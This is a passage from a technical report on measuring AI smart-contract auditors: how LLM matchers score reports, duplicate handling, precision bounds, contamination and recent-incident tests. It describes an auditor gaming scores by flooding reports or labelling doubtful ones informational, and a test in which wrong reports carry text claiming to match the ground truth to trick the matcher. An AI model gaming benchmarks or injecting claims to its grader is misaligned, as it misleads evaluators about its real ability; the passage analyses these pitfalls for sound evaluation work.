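| A valid bug missing from the ground truth | No effect | False positive |

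An AI auditor's scores can depend heavily on whether partial matches count. Suppose a project has 10 findings and the auditor files 20 reports, with four exact matches, three partial matches and 13 unmatched reports. Counting partial matches as well as exact ones raises its recall from 40% to 70% and its precision over all 20 reports from 20% to 35%. Evaluators should therefore publish the numbers of exact and partial matches separately.

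The order of the findings can also affect the AuditAgent score. Suppose report 1 matches findings A and B, while report 2 matches only A. If the program starts with A and picks report 1, no matching report remains for B, and recall is 1/2. If it starts with B, it pairs report 1 with B and report 2 with A, so recall is 2/2. An algorithm that first records all possible matches and then chooses the largest set of one-to-one pairs would give 2/2 in either order.

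An AI auditor that submits more reports has more chances of a false match. Suppose the model reads reports in batches of ten and wrongly accepts a report in 1% of batches. For a bug that the auditor missed, the chance of a false match is 1% with ten reports and 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, with a hundred.

*Hound* (2025), a paper on an AI auditor of the same name, reports results on five ScaBench projects with 109 known findings. Hound had 34 matches with a precision of 9.3%, compared with nine matches and 12.2% for the baseline. These figures imply about 366 reports from Hound and 74 from the baseline. At an error rate of 1% per batch, roughly six of Hound's matches and two of the baseline's would be false. Hound would still be well ahead, but a smaller lead could be entirely due to producing more reports.

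Informational reports are exempt from counting as false positives, but the published steps do not exclude them from matching known bugs. An AI auditor could apparently improve its precision by labelling all its doubtful reports as informational, since it could gain matches from them without risking false positives.

Other evaluators compare different details. For its contest data, *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* uses a modified ScaBench scorer that matches reports to known bugs by code location and vulnerability category. This scorer could accept a report of the wrong bug if both bugs are in the same function and category. For its data from real attacks, the paper uses a stricter comparison of root cause, entry point and attack path. *SBVUL* (2026), a paper on locating vulnerable lines of code, adds a language model to check explanations,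 because an AI auditor can pick the right line for the wrong reason.

### Testing matchers with altered reports

Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex as matchers for EVMbench. They had GPT-5 rewrite the benchmark's known findings in three ways, with 120 cases of each kind. The first kind contained small changes but still identified the right bug, so the matcher should accept it. The second changed the bug into a different one. The third described the wrong bug and began with text claiming that the report matched the ground truth, to test whether this would trick the matcher.

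| Matcher | Valid variants accepted | Wrong variants accepted | Wrong variants with misleading text accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 120 (100%) | 3 (2.5%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 120 (100%) | 1 (0.8%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 120 (100%) | 1 (0.8%) | 1 (0.8%) |

All three matchers accepted the same wrong variant of a bug in the Init Capital project. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a faulty test case, because the rewritten finding was still very similar to the real bug. So the newer models may have made no real mistakes on the wrong variants.

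Errors at these rates would barely affect a benchmark score. If an AI auditor truly found 40 of EVMbench's 120 bugs, GPT-5 would wrongly count about 2.5% of the other 80, or two bugs, as found, raising measured recall from 33% to 35%. With 120 cases, the 95% range for GPT-5's error rate is about 0.5% to 7%, so the effect could be somewhat larger.

The altered reports are probably easier to judge than real ones. GPT-5 wrote them from the right answer, with instructions either to preserve it or to change it substantially, so most should be clearly right or clearly wrong. The valid variants also started from the original wording, whereas an AI auditor has to describe the bug in its own words, often in a long report that covers many other problems.

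A near-miss report can share almost everything with the known bug except its cause. Suppose the known bug is that `withdraw` calculates each user's share from a token balance that an attacker can inflate by sending tokens to the contract. An AI auditor reports that `withdraw` rounds each share incorrectly. Both findings involve the same calculation and a loss of users' money. But fixing the rounding would not prevent the attack, so the matcher should not count the report as a match.

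Such mistakes are common, at least among older models. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models, including Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on vulnerable and repaired versions of ordinary software. Of the models' correct verdicts, 30.3% rested on incorrect reasoning, which a test that checked only the verdict would have missed.

### Agreement between matchers and people

*Beyond True or False* also compared its GPT-5 matcher's decisions with those of human experts on a sample of 200 explanations that GPT-5 had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. The experts disagreed with 1.5% of the acceptances and 9% of the rejections. GPT-5 was therefore more likely to reject a correct explanation than to accept a wrong one, which the test with altered reports did not reveal.

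An evaluator can use a sample like this to correct a detection rate:

corrected matches = accepted × (1 − share of acceptances that are wrong) + rejected × share of rejections that are wrong

For an AI auditor with 57 accepted and 63 rejected findings on EVMbench, these error rates would give 57 × 0.985 + 63 × 0.09 = 61.8 matches, raising recall from 47.5% to about 51.5%. This is only an illustration, because many rejections on EVMbench concern bugs the AI auditor never mentioned, and a matcher should rarely get those wrong. Evaluators need to check a sample from their own test.

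The same tendency to reject correct reports appears in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), which presents an AI auditor called Creed. Two security researchers independently checked 50 randomly chosen reports and agreed on all of them. The GPT-5.4 matcher gave the same answer on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every match that GPT-5.4 had accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake.

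The matcher agreed with people 96% of the time, but one that rejected every report would have agreed roughly 86% of the time, because only about one in seven reports in the evaluation was a match. Creed received credit for 39 of 50 known bugs, a recall of 78%. The matcher had wrongly rejected its reports of two others, and counting those would have raised its recall to 82%.

Other comparisons found lower agreement. For *VulInstruct* (2025), two researchers checked 50 decisions by GPT-5 and agreed with 82% of them. The paper also cites 92% agreement for GPT-4o in an earlier study called CORRECT. *The Deception Delta* (2026) is closer to contest data because it concerns smart contracts. Its best matcher agreed with a single expert on 36 of 50 cases, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.64. However, the matchers had to choose among six verdicts, including one for an invented attack.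 More categories leave more room for disagreement, so this result doesn't prove that smart contracts are harder to match.

Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for EVMbench's matcher or the AuditAgent scorer using real reports on contest code. The best available estimates come from other kinds of software and slightly different tasks.

The choice of matcher matters most when two AI auditors have similar scores. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) tested a change to its auditing method under strict matching. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the matcher, the change produced two more matches, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro it produced two fewer. Evaluators who rely on small differences should therefore use matchers from at least two model families and have people resolve the disagreements.

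A report can correctly match a known bug and still explain it with flawed reasoning. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), language models judging reasoning about memory bugs in C and C++ missed 87% of the flaws that a more structured check found. A matcher that checks only for the right root cause is probably even less likely to catch a mistaken step in the explanation.

Running the AI auditor on repaired code is a further check. If it reports the same bug after the fix, it may have flagged suspicious-looking code without identifying the actual fault. In the Creed study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a simple prompt correctly described 34 of the 50 bugs, but it also reported eight of these in the repaired versions. Creed correctly described 39 and reported six of them again in the repaired code. EVMbench's patch tasks could support a similar test, since they require code in which the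 known attacks no longer work.

### Repeated and bundled reports from the same AI auditor

AI auditors often report a bug more than once, especially if they analyse each file separately or combine several runs. An auditor that analyses files separately can report a fault in a shared helper once for every file that uses it. Code4rena contests counted several submissions of one bug by the same participant as one. The AuditAgent scorer credits the first exact match and counts the remaining copies as false positives.

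Suppose an AI auditor files 12 reports. Five describe the same known bug, three describe three other known bugs, and four match nothing. Its precision depends on how the evaluator treats the copies:

- 4 / 12 = 33% if the extra copies count as false alarms
- 4 / 8 = 50% if the evaluator merges the copies first
- 8 / 12 = 67% if every copy counts as a valid report

Recall is the same in all three cases. The second figure best describes how many distinct claims are correct, but a user who must read all 12 reports also needs to know the number of reports. Evaluators should publish the number of reports before and after merging.

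Bundled reports cause the opposite problem. If one report describes three bugs, the AuditAgent scorer can credit only one of them, while EVMbench can credit all three. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, avoided this when they compared 24 combinations of models and supporting software on a private list of bugs in a production codebase. They split each bundled report into claims, assigned every claim to a known root cause or created a new entry, and gave each run at most one credit per root cause.

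Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching AI reports to known bugs the hardest part of scaling up their study, because models describe the same cause in different words and places. They examined reports that the AI auditors had discarded but that later turned out to be valid. After an initial grouping, 84 groups of these reports still appeared to describe new bugs. A full check then assigned repeated bugs to 55 existing entries and left 27 new ones. Without the full check, the study would have greatly overstated the number of additional bugs.

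Some AI auditors merge their own reports before submitting them. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a security-firmware auditor that combines several uses of the same unsafe helper into one finding, which also avoids a separate review of each copy. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for automated bug-finding systems, repeated submissions reduced a team's score. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes one entry, which first compared where the program crashed. If the locations differed, three language models voted on whether the crashes had the same cause.

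This merging can lower an AI auditor's recall if the auditor and the benchmark follow different rules. The software in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study instructed models not to treat bugs of the same kind in different locations as duplicates, whereas a Sherlock judge might merge them. Conversely, an AI auditor that merges the three missing owner checks into one report could match only one of three separate findings under the AuditAgent scorer. Evaluators can prevent this by splitting the AI auditor's reports into individual claims and grouping those claims by the same rule as the ground truth.

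## Measuring false positives when the ground truth is incomplete

Some of an AI auditor's reports usually match nothing in the ground truth. Counting them all as false positives can understate precision, and nobody knows by how much until someone reads them.

### What an unmatched report can describe

An unmatched report may be wrong about the code. It may also describe a valid bug that participants missed, a known issue, an out-of-scope bug, or a real weakness too minor for the contest's list. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares language models with the security firm Snyk's scanner on JavaScript code, lists a similar mixture of model mistakes, loosely related review comments, and probable bugs that the scanner had missed.

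These cases need different scoring rules:

| What the report describes | How to score it |
|---|---|
| An attack that doesn't work | Invalid |
| An attack that needs a trusted party to turn hostile | Invalid, with a separate count |
| A serious bug missing from the ground truth | Valid |
| A real but minor bug | Valid at its true severity, but invalid as a claim of a serious bug |
| A known issue or a bug outside the scope | Leave out, or count as invalid if the auditor had the list of exclusions |

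Evaluators should merge repeated reports and correct the matcher's mistakes before they apply these rules.

A newly confirmed bug should raise an auditor's precision but not change its recall. Suppose two AI auditors each detect 6 of a contest's 10 findings, and reviewers who read only the first auditor's unmatched reports confirm three new bugs. If the evaluator added these to the ground truth, the first auditor's recall would rise from 60% to 9 / 13, or 69%, while the second auditor's would fall to 6 / 13, or 46%. The second auditor may have found new bugs too, but nobody reviewed its unmatched reports. Publishing the new bugs as a separate count is fairer.

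The choice of rules can change the result more than the quality of the auditor does. In the Fusaka contest, the *SPECA* team submitted 54 AI-assisted reports, and the organisers accepted 17. The team sorted the 37 rejected reports by cause:

- 21 relied on an assumption about trust that contradicted the contest's rules
- 8 described known or previously reported issues
- 5 misread the code or reasoned incorrectly
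- 3 were out of scope

Under the contest's rules, precision was 17 / 54, or 31%. Leaving out the known, duplicate and out-of-scope reports raises it to 17 / 43, or 40%. Counting only the five mistaken analyses as false raises it to 49 / 54, or 91%. The last figure is too generous, because a sponsor has no use for an attack that depends on a component it has decided to trust, but it does indicate that the system's main weakness was its trust assumptions rather than its reading of code. Its prompts treated data from one part of the Ethereum software as untrusted, whereas the contest treated that part as trusted. This mistake accounts for all 21 reports in the largest group. The team wrote explicit trust assumptions into its next version, but the follow-up test measured recall, so it is unclear how many false reports the change prevents.

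### Why recall alone rewards flooding

Suppose a contest has 10 findings. Auditor A files 12 reports and auditor B files 300, and each describes six of the findings. Both have a recall of 60%, so EVMbench would give them the same score. Someone using auditor B would have to read 25 times as many reports to find the same six bugs.

Auditor B could even overtake A by filing more reports. A program could name every common type of bug in every function, and some of its guesses would be right. Peng and colleagues warn that auditors could score well on EVMbench by over-reporting, because it doesn't penalize false reports. The strict matcher limits this strategy, because a guess has to include the right cause as well as the right place.

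Recall tends to rise with the number of reports. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 repositories of ordinary software, then compared the results with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The correlation between recall and the number of reports was 0.94. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna filed 2,027 reports and found 5.3% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning effort, and filed 6,636 and found 17.3% at its highest. The share of reports that matched a bug barely changed (6.5% and 7.1%), so the extra reports were about as good as the rest, and a high count is not proof of padding.

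Higher recall does not always require more reports. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that look for planted defects by using an app's graphical interface. Claude's Opus model found more of the defects with the Claude Code scaffold than with a simple scaffold, even though it filed fewer reports (237 versus 383). Readers can't see this kind of improvement if an evaluator publishes recall without the number of reports.

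### What a "false positive rate" measures

In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that a test wrongly marks as positive:

false positive rate = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

A medical test that wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 healthy people has a false positive rate of 5%. The calculation works because healthy people can be counted. An audit has no obvious equivalent, because a true negative would be a place in the code with no bug and no reported bug, and nobody has defined what counts as a place.

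Suppose a project has 5,000 lines in 200 functions, and ten of the functions contain one bug each. An AI auditor files 20 reports about 20 different functions. Eight are right and 12 concern functions without bugs. Its false positive rate is

- 12 / 190 = 6.3% if each function counts as one case
- 12 / 4,990 = 0.24% if each line does

Of the 20 reports, 12 (60%) are false, which neither figure shows. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, and it equals 1 minus precision.

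Papers on AI auditors often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of reported findings that are false. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, the January 2026 paper on Heimdallr, gives "false positive rates" of 31% to 49%. A note under its results defines the rate as false positives divided by the total found, and each rate and the corresponding precision add up to 100%. In statistics, the term means the share of actual negatives that are flagged, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Heimdallr flags about half of all sound code.

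The builder of a test can calculate an actual false positive rate when they label safe examples as negatives. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) does this and reports the counts of true and false negatives along with the rate. The rate still depends on which safe examples the builder chose, and it doesn't predict how many false reports the same model would produce on a whole repository.

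*A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) tests tools that look for software components with known vulnerabilities. It calls unmatched results "ground-truth-relative false positives" and the matched share "overlap", because an unmatched result may be correct.

### Upper and lower bounds on precision

Even without reading the unmatched reports, an evaluator can calculate the lowest possible precision. Let N be the number of reports after merging and exclusions, and M the number that match the ground truth. If every match is correct, at least M reports are valid, so

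precision ≥ M / N

Reviewing some of the unmatched reports narrows the range. If reviewers confirm v of them as valid and f as false, then

(M + v) / N ≤ precision ≤ (N − f) / N

Suppose an AI auditor files 60 reports and 12 match the contest's known findings. Its precision is at least 12 / 60, or 20%, and could be as high as 100%. Experts then review 24 of the 48 unmatched reports and find that 6 are valid and 18 are false. Precision is now between 18 / 60 (30%) and 42 / 60 (70%).

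If the experts chose the 24 reports at random, the sample also supports an estimate. A quarter of the sample was valid, so about 12 of all 48 unmatched reports should be. Estimated precision is (12 + 12) / 60, or 40%. Writing U for the number of unmatched reports, n for the sample size and p for the valid share of the sample, the general formulas are

- estimated precision = (M + U × p) / N
- standard error = (U / N) × √( p × (1 − p) / n × (1 − n / U) )

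The last factor lowers the standard error when the sample covers much of the pile, because fewer reports remain unchecked. In the example, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of about 30% to 50%. Small samples give much wider ranges. *GUITAR-Bench* audits 20 unmatched reports per agent, and if half of a sample that size were valid, the 95% range for the valid share would be about 28% to 72%.

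The sample has to be random. Reviewers who start with the most convincing reports will overestimate the share that is valid. If they draw equal numbers of reports from groups of different sizes, such as two projects, they need to weight the results by group size.

#### Applying the lower bound to EVMbench

Nethermind calls it "structurally impossible" to calculate a false positive rate from EVMbench, because the benchmark contains only some of each audit's findings. The exact rate cannot be calculated, but the number of reports an auditor makes is enough to set a lower bound on its precision. Nethermind published the number of reports for its own AI auditor, which discards doubtful reports in a validation step before the user sees them.

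| | Before validation | After validation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 3,230 | 798 |
| Recall | 74% | 67% |
| Known bugs found (of 120) | about 89 | about 80 |
| Lowest possible precision | 3% | 10% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published percentages and assume one matching report per bug. Nethermind calls the 3,230 and 798 "flagged findings" in one place and false positives in another. If these counts exclude the matching reports, the lower bound after validation is 9%.

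Validation removed about 2,430 reports and lost eight or nine known bugs, about one for every 280 reports removed. About one in ten of the reports it kept matched a known bug. Validation was therefore good at separating real bugs from false positives, at least for known bugs.

True precision is probably well above 10%, because EVMbench's list omits every medium- and low-severity finding. An evaluator could raise the lower bound with little effort by comparing the unmatched reports with the full contest results before asking any expert to read them. Nethermind also compares its 67% recall with 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2, but gives no report counts for those models. Without those counts, readers can't tell how much of Nethermind's lead came from filing more reports.

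#### How far the lower bound can be from the truth

Paina and colleagues found that at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched the reference list. To find out how many of the others were real, they gave 100 reports from each of nine models to a panel of language models. Two models judged each report, and two others judged it if the first two disagreed. The judges had to produce a proof of concept that triggered the bug. The judges confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports, so overall precision was about 85%, ten times the lower bound obtained by counting only matched reports.

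The researchers also graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports on which both reached a verdict. On the other 49 (27%), at least one side reached no verdict. The 84% figure leaves out reports on which the panel reached no verdict. These are probably the hardest to judge, and if many of them are false, including them would lower the figure.

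The lower bound was still somewhat useful for comparing models. Three of the four models with the lowest matched share also had the lowest share of valid reports, at 64% to 73%, compared with 89% to 95% for the others.

A valid report can also be unwanted. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs the models reported would remain unfixed for at least ten years. So even if 85% of reports are true, maintainers might ignore most of them. Contests have a stricter standard, since a judge also decides whether a bug is in scope and severe enough to earn money. Reviewers of unmatched reports should apply the rules of the contest that supplied the ground truth. Otherwise the matched and unmatched reports meet different standards, and adding them together makes little sense.

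### Heimdallr's manual check

The Heimdallr team tested its AI auditor on 30 Sherlock contests. An automatic scorer first marked every report absent from the contest results as a possible false positive. The team then checked these reports by hand and counted any confirmed bug as a true positive.

Heimdallr has its own filter, the Verifier. It re-examines each suspected bug together with the surrounding code, which might contain a safeguard such as a reentrancy lock in the calling function. It then merges reports with the same cause and discards reports of attacks that depend on a dishonest administrator or a broken outside service. The team ran the system with and without this filter, using six models from 2025.

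| Model | Recall without filter | Recall with filter | Precision without filter | Precision with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 79% | 23% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 62% | 14% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 57% | 31% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 40% | 28% | 64% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 45% | 35% | 37% | 63% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 38% | 33% | 29% | 69% |

Dividing recall by precision gives the approximate number of reports per known bug. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Heimdallr filed about 400 reports for every 100 known bugs without the filter and about 150 with it. The filter removed about 250 reports but also lost 13 or 14 of the 100 bugs. According to the paper, 8% of the valid bugs the filter discarded were high severity and none were critical.

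GPT-oss-20B, one of the smaller models, has the highest precision with the filter and the lowest recall. The team suggests that larger models wrongly infer complex attacks from harmless code. Precision, like recall, is easy to raise on its own, because an auditor can report only its highest-confidence findings.

The abstract of the Heimdallr paper reports a detection rate of 92.45% on contests at $2.31 per 10,000 lines. The detection rate comes from the version without the filter. The cost and the "false positive rate" of at most 49% come from the version with the filter, so no single configuration achieved both rates.

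The manual check is sensible, but the paper doesn't give the number of reports reclassified from false to true positives, so readers can't recover the lower bound on precision or judge how much the figures depend on the team's own decisions. The paper also describes the check only for Heimdallr's reports. The three rival tools have precisions of 1%, 2.5% and 20% on the same contests. If nobody reviewed their unmatched reports, these figures are lower bounds while Heimdallr's are not, so the true gap could be smaller.

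To avoid such doubts, evaluators can mix the unmatched reports from all the auditors, remove the names and have outside reviewers judge them. For each auditor, they can then publish how many reports matched, how many unmatched reports the reviewers confirmed, and how many they rejected.

### Precision among the first k reports

Few users read 300 reports, but many would read the first ten. Precision at k measures how good those are:

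precision at k = valid reports among the first k / k

If auditor B from the flooding example ranks its six correct reports among its first 12, its precision at 12 is 50%, the same as A's. The other 288 reports then do little harm, because the user can stop reading after the first 12.

Dedaub compared AI auditors with its own past audits using k = 10. On average, the ten most severe reports included 4.5 known bugs, which gives a precision at 10 of 45%, and 1.1 new serious bugs, which raise it to 56%. According to Mansouri, the AI auditors had rated the remaining 4.4 reports as low severity or informational, so Dedaub's staff did not review them by hand. Precision at 10 for bugs of any severity is therefore between 56%, if none of these reports were correct, and 100%, if all of them were.

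When nobody reviews the unmatched reports, the number of known bugs limits precision among the first k reports. EVMbench has an average of three bugs per repository. In a repository with three, an auditor that reports every known bug once can match only three of its first ten reports, a precision of 30%. For benchmarks like this, evaluators could instead measure recall among the first k reports, which can reach 100% as long as k is at least the number of known bugs.

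Precision at k also depends on the order of the reports. Auditors may sort them by severity or by confidence, and when they sort by severity, a wrong label can push a serious bug out of the first ten. Evaluators should fix k and the order before they see any results. If an auditor files only three reports on a project, evaluators should divide the number of valid reports by three instead of ten, because no one had to review another seven.

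A team that enters a live contest makes a similar selection when it decides what to submit. Heimdallr generated 131 reports in three live contests. Only one of those contests had final results, and the team had submitted only its highest-confidence report there. The judges accepted it, but one accepted report is very weak evidence about the quality of the others.

### Reviewer time per valid bug

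The harm from false reports is mostly the time that people spend rejecting them. If every report takes t minutes to review, then

review time per valid bug = t × number of reports / number of distinct valid bugs

The *SPECA* team recorded spending about 10 minutes checking each report's main claim, and another 30 finishing the proof of concept and write-up for those that went forward. If all 54 submissions went through both stages, they took 36 hours, or a little over two hours for each of the 17 valid ones. The true figure is higher because the team also checked reports that it then discarded. None of the 17 was above low severity, so evaluators should calculate review time separately for serious bugs.

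At ten minutes per report, reading all 3,230 reports would take about 540 hours, or six hours per known bug. Reading the 798 that remain after Nethermind's validation step would take 133 hours, or 100 minutes per known bug. Validation therefore saves roughly 405 hours of reading but misses eight or nine known bugs, which is about 48 hours saved per missed bug.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the bugs are worth. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, 48 hours cost $7,200. The only participant to find the high-severity bug in the Numoen contest earned about $17,600 for it, so some sponsors might prefer the unfiltered reports. A developer who runs the auditor after every code change would probably want the filter.

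Peng and colleagues write that an auditor that produces 20 reports, only three of them real, creates more work than it saves. At 10 minutes each, the 20 reports would take 200 minutes to review, or about 67 minutes per real bug. That seems worthwhile if each of the three bugs could let an attacker empty the contract, but not if they are trivial. But the 10-minute figure comes from one team working on Ethereum client software, and a plausible but false report about a complicated contract could take much longer to reject.

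### Tests on code believed to be clean

On code without bugs, every report is false, so nobody has to decide which ones are valid. Gulamov, in *CTFBench*, proposes a test with two sets of small contracts. Each contract in one set has a single planted bug, and the contracts in the other have none. The test produces two scores:

- vulnerability detection rate = planted bugs found / planted bugs
- overreporting index = false reports on the clean contracts / lines of code in them

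A language model, DeepSeek R1, does the matching and counts the false reports. The scores are averages over three runs. An index of 0.01 means one false report per 100 lines. Gulamov plots the detection rate against this index instead of combining them, since some users can tolerate more false reports than others. One auditor is clearly better than another only if it has both a higher detection rate and a lower index.

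Dividing the number of false reports by lines of code allows comparisons between sets of different sizes, but it assumes that false reports grow in proportion to the code. An auditor that always files ten false reports would have an index of 0.1 on a 100-line contract and 0.002 on a 5,000-line project. Results from small contracts therefore may not apply to contest repositories. The index also excludes false reports on the contracts with planted bugs, where an auditor might behave differently.

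A clean set of only a few files is a weak test for false positives. *CyberLLM* (2026) reports a precision of 100% for a system that looks for vulnerabilities in car software. Its formula counts false reports only in two clean control files, so false reports in the vulnerable files don't lower the figure. The developers had also checked that those two files triggered none of the system's built-in rules. Even without that check, a system that raised false alarms on half of all clean files would have a 25% chance of raising none on these two.

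If an auditor raises no alarm on n clean projects, then with 95% confidence, the share of clean projects on which it would raise one is below about 3 / n. This rule comes from solving (1 − x)^n = 0.05, where x is that share, and works well once n is above about 20. An evaluator would need 30 clean projects without a false alarm to show that the share is below 10%.

Repaired code is easier to obtain than clean code. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) tested a system that looks for missing permission checks in web applications, using 30 published vulnerabilities and the fixed version of the code for each. The system found 19 of the vulnerabilities but also reported two of them in the fixed versions. Each fixed version is known not to contain one particular bug, so the test gives a false positive rate in the statistical sense, of at least 2 / 30, or 7%. That rate covers only repeated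 reports of the known bug. A language model that checked all of the system's findings confirmed 51% of them.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), a study of one company's code that measures only recall, suggests measuring precision on code with no known vulnerabilities. For smart contracts, evaluators could use contests that produced no serious findings, which benchmarks tend to leave out. The number of serious reports an AI auditor makes on such code is an upper bound on the number of false ones, because some may describe bugs that everyone missed. Expert review can only lower that bound, whereas on code with known bugs it can only raise the lower bound on precision.

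## Memorised contest reports and tests on unseen code

A model trained on a contest's report may be able to name the bugs without finding them in the code. Its detection rate on that contest would then be a poor guide to its performance on a new project. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of benchmark code or findings in training data. Contamination is hard to measure because few developers publish the data they train on.

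### How the answers leak

Contest reports are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text. *On the Shoulders of Giants* also recommends using Code4rena reports both to evaluate models and to fine-tune them, which means training them further on a narrow set of examples. Anyone who fine-tuned a model on the GiAnt corpus and then tested it on EVMbench would be testing it largely on its own training material.

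Removing the contest's report from the training data would not remove every description of the bugs, because projects often commission several reviews of the same code. Symbiotic's *Audits*, the blockchain project's list of its reviews, includes a Sherlock contest on the Relay contracts in July 2025, two other reviews in May and two more in September. The later reports may discuss the contest's bugs and their repairs. The repaired code can also leak answers, because a model trained on the current version of a function may detect that the contest version lacks a line, even if the training data included no report about it.

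During the test, answers can leak through a web search for the project's name or through files in the repository. The sponsor's list of known issues is harmless if the ground truth leaves out the bugs it describes, but it reveals answers if an evaluator has added those bugs back.

Developers can also build the answers into the scaffold. In *Shuttle*, a model repeatedly rewrites the workflow's steps based on the bugs that the workflow missed. In an early trial with few restrictions, recall on ten development projects rose from 25.2% to 88.5% in five rounds. On four other projects, it averaged 63.9% and ranged from 31% to 96%. The team then hid project names, source code and known bugs from the model that proposed revisions, and had another model reject any rule that suited only one project. Under these restrictions, recall was 82.1% on ten development projects and 70.3% on thirteen others.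 The gap fell from about 25 points to 12, although the two trials used different projects. The model's weights never changed, so its training data can explain the gap only if that data covered the development projects better than the others.

### What blocking the web and canary strings prevent

Blocking web access stops an AI auditor from looking up the contest report during the test, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

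Some tests cannot block the network completely. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of past attacks in which the AI auditor has to fetch the contract from the blockchain. A filter allows connections only to the model provider, servers that hold past states of the blockchain, and block explorers, which are searchable records of contracts and transactions. Block explorers also record later transactions, including the attack itself. The detection task withholds the tool for tracing transactions, which removes the easiest way to find the answer. Evaluators who copy this design should also check that the explorer returns nothing from after the chosen date.

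EVMbench's canary string doesn't cover the contest reports, and it keeps the benchmark's own files out of training only if developers search their data for the string and delete the files that contain it. A model that can complete the string from its first half almost certainly trained on text that contained it. Failing to complete it proves little, since models don't memorise much of their training data and may have trained on copies of the contest reports from elsewhere.

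### EVMbench's dates and the missing evidence

Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of EVMbench's 40 contests ended before August 2025, so their reports may be in the training data of recent models. According to OpenZeppelin, that data ends in May 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, and in August 2025 for GPT-5.2. A few of the 36 contests may have ended too late for the Claude models' cutoff, especially because platforms publish reports some time after a contest closes. But most of the reports were available before any of these cutoffs.

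The problem has grown since then. The latest repository in EVMbench dates from January 2026, and the benchmark's answers have been public since February. Dedaub's tests in autumn 2026 used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both released later. Unless a developer states an earlier training cutoff, evaluators should assume a model this recent could have been trained on all 40 projects and the benchmark itself.

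Nobody has shown that the models remember the reports. Peng and colleagues acknowledge they have no direct evidence of memorisation, and OpenZeppelin also argues only from dates. Some of Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a public report is often not enough for a model to find the bugs. The Coinbase, TraitForge and Wildcat contests ran between March and August 2024, well before the cutoffs, yet the 26 configurations detected an average of only 4% of the bugs in them. In the March 2024 Abracadabra contest, every configuration missed a high-severity rounding error. The Sequence contest was in October 2025, after the cutoffs, and no configuration found either of its bugs. The Sequence result fits memorisation, but the models did almost as badly on Coinbase, TraitForge and Wildcat.

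A correct answer may not show whether a model worked out a bug from the code or remembered it from the contest report. The Coinbase contest, for example, concerned a digital wallet with several owners. One function removed an owner by position in the list, and anyone could replay a signed removal on another blockchain, where the same position might belong to somebody else. Only Claude Opus 4.6 found this bug, and it recommended removing owners by identity instead, which is the repair the developers made.

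Evaluators could test for memorisation more directly by giving a model a project's name and contest date, but not the code, and asking for the high-severity findings. A specific, correct answer would have to come from memory or a guess. Asking the same question about contests with unpublished results would show how often models guess correctly.

### The test on 22 recent incidents

Peng and colleagues instead tested the models on newer bugs, taken from 22 attacks on deployed contracts that all happened after mid-February 2026. The newest model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out on 19 February, and the experiments ended on 8 March, so descriptions of the attacks could not have been in the training data. Each attack had to have caused a confirmed financial loss through a single high-severity logic flaw, and the contract's source code had to be available or recoverable.

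Eight configurations attempted the detection task. The table compares their results with those on EVMbench, using the scores from OpenAI's own scaffold for GPT-5.3-Codex. The third column gives the share of EVMbench projects in which each configuration found at least one known bug.

| Configuration | EVMbench recall | EVMbench projects with a bug found | Incidents detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 75% | 65.0% (13 of 20) |
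| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 77% | 30.0% (6 of 20) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 60% | 55.0% (11 of 20) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, low effort | 27.5% | 57.5% | 54.5% (12 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, highest effort | 25.0% | 55% | 50.0% (11 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 47.5% | 59.1% (13 of 22) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, medium effort | 21.7% | 50% | 45.5% (10 of 22) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 47.5% | 42.9% (9 of 21) |

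Some totals are below 22 because the software timed out or the grading failed. If those cases counted as misses, Claude Opus 4.6 would have 13 of 22 and tie with GPT-5.3-Codex at high effort.

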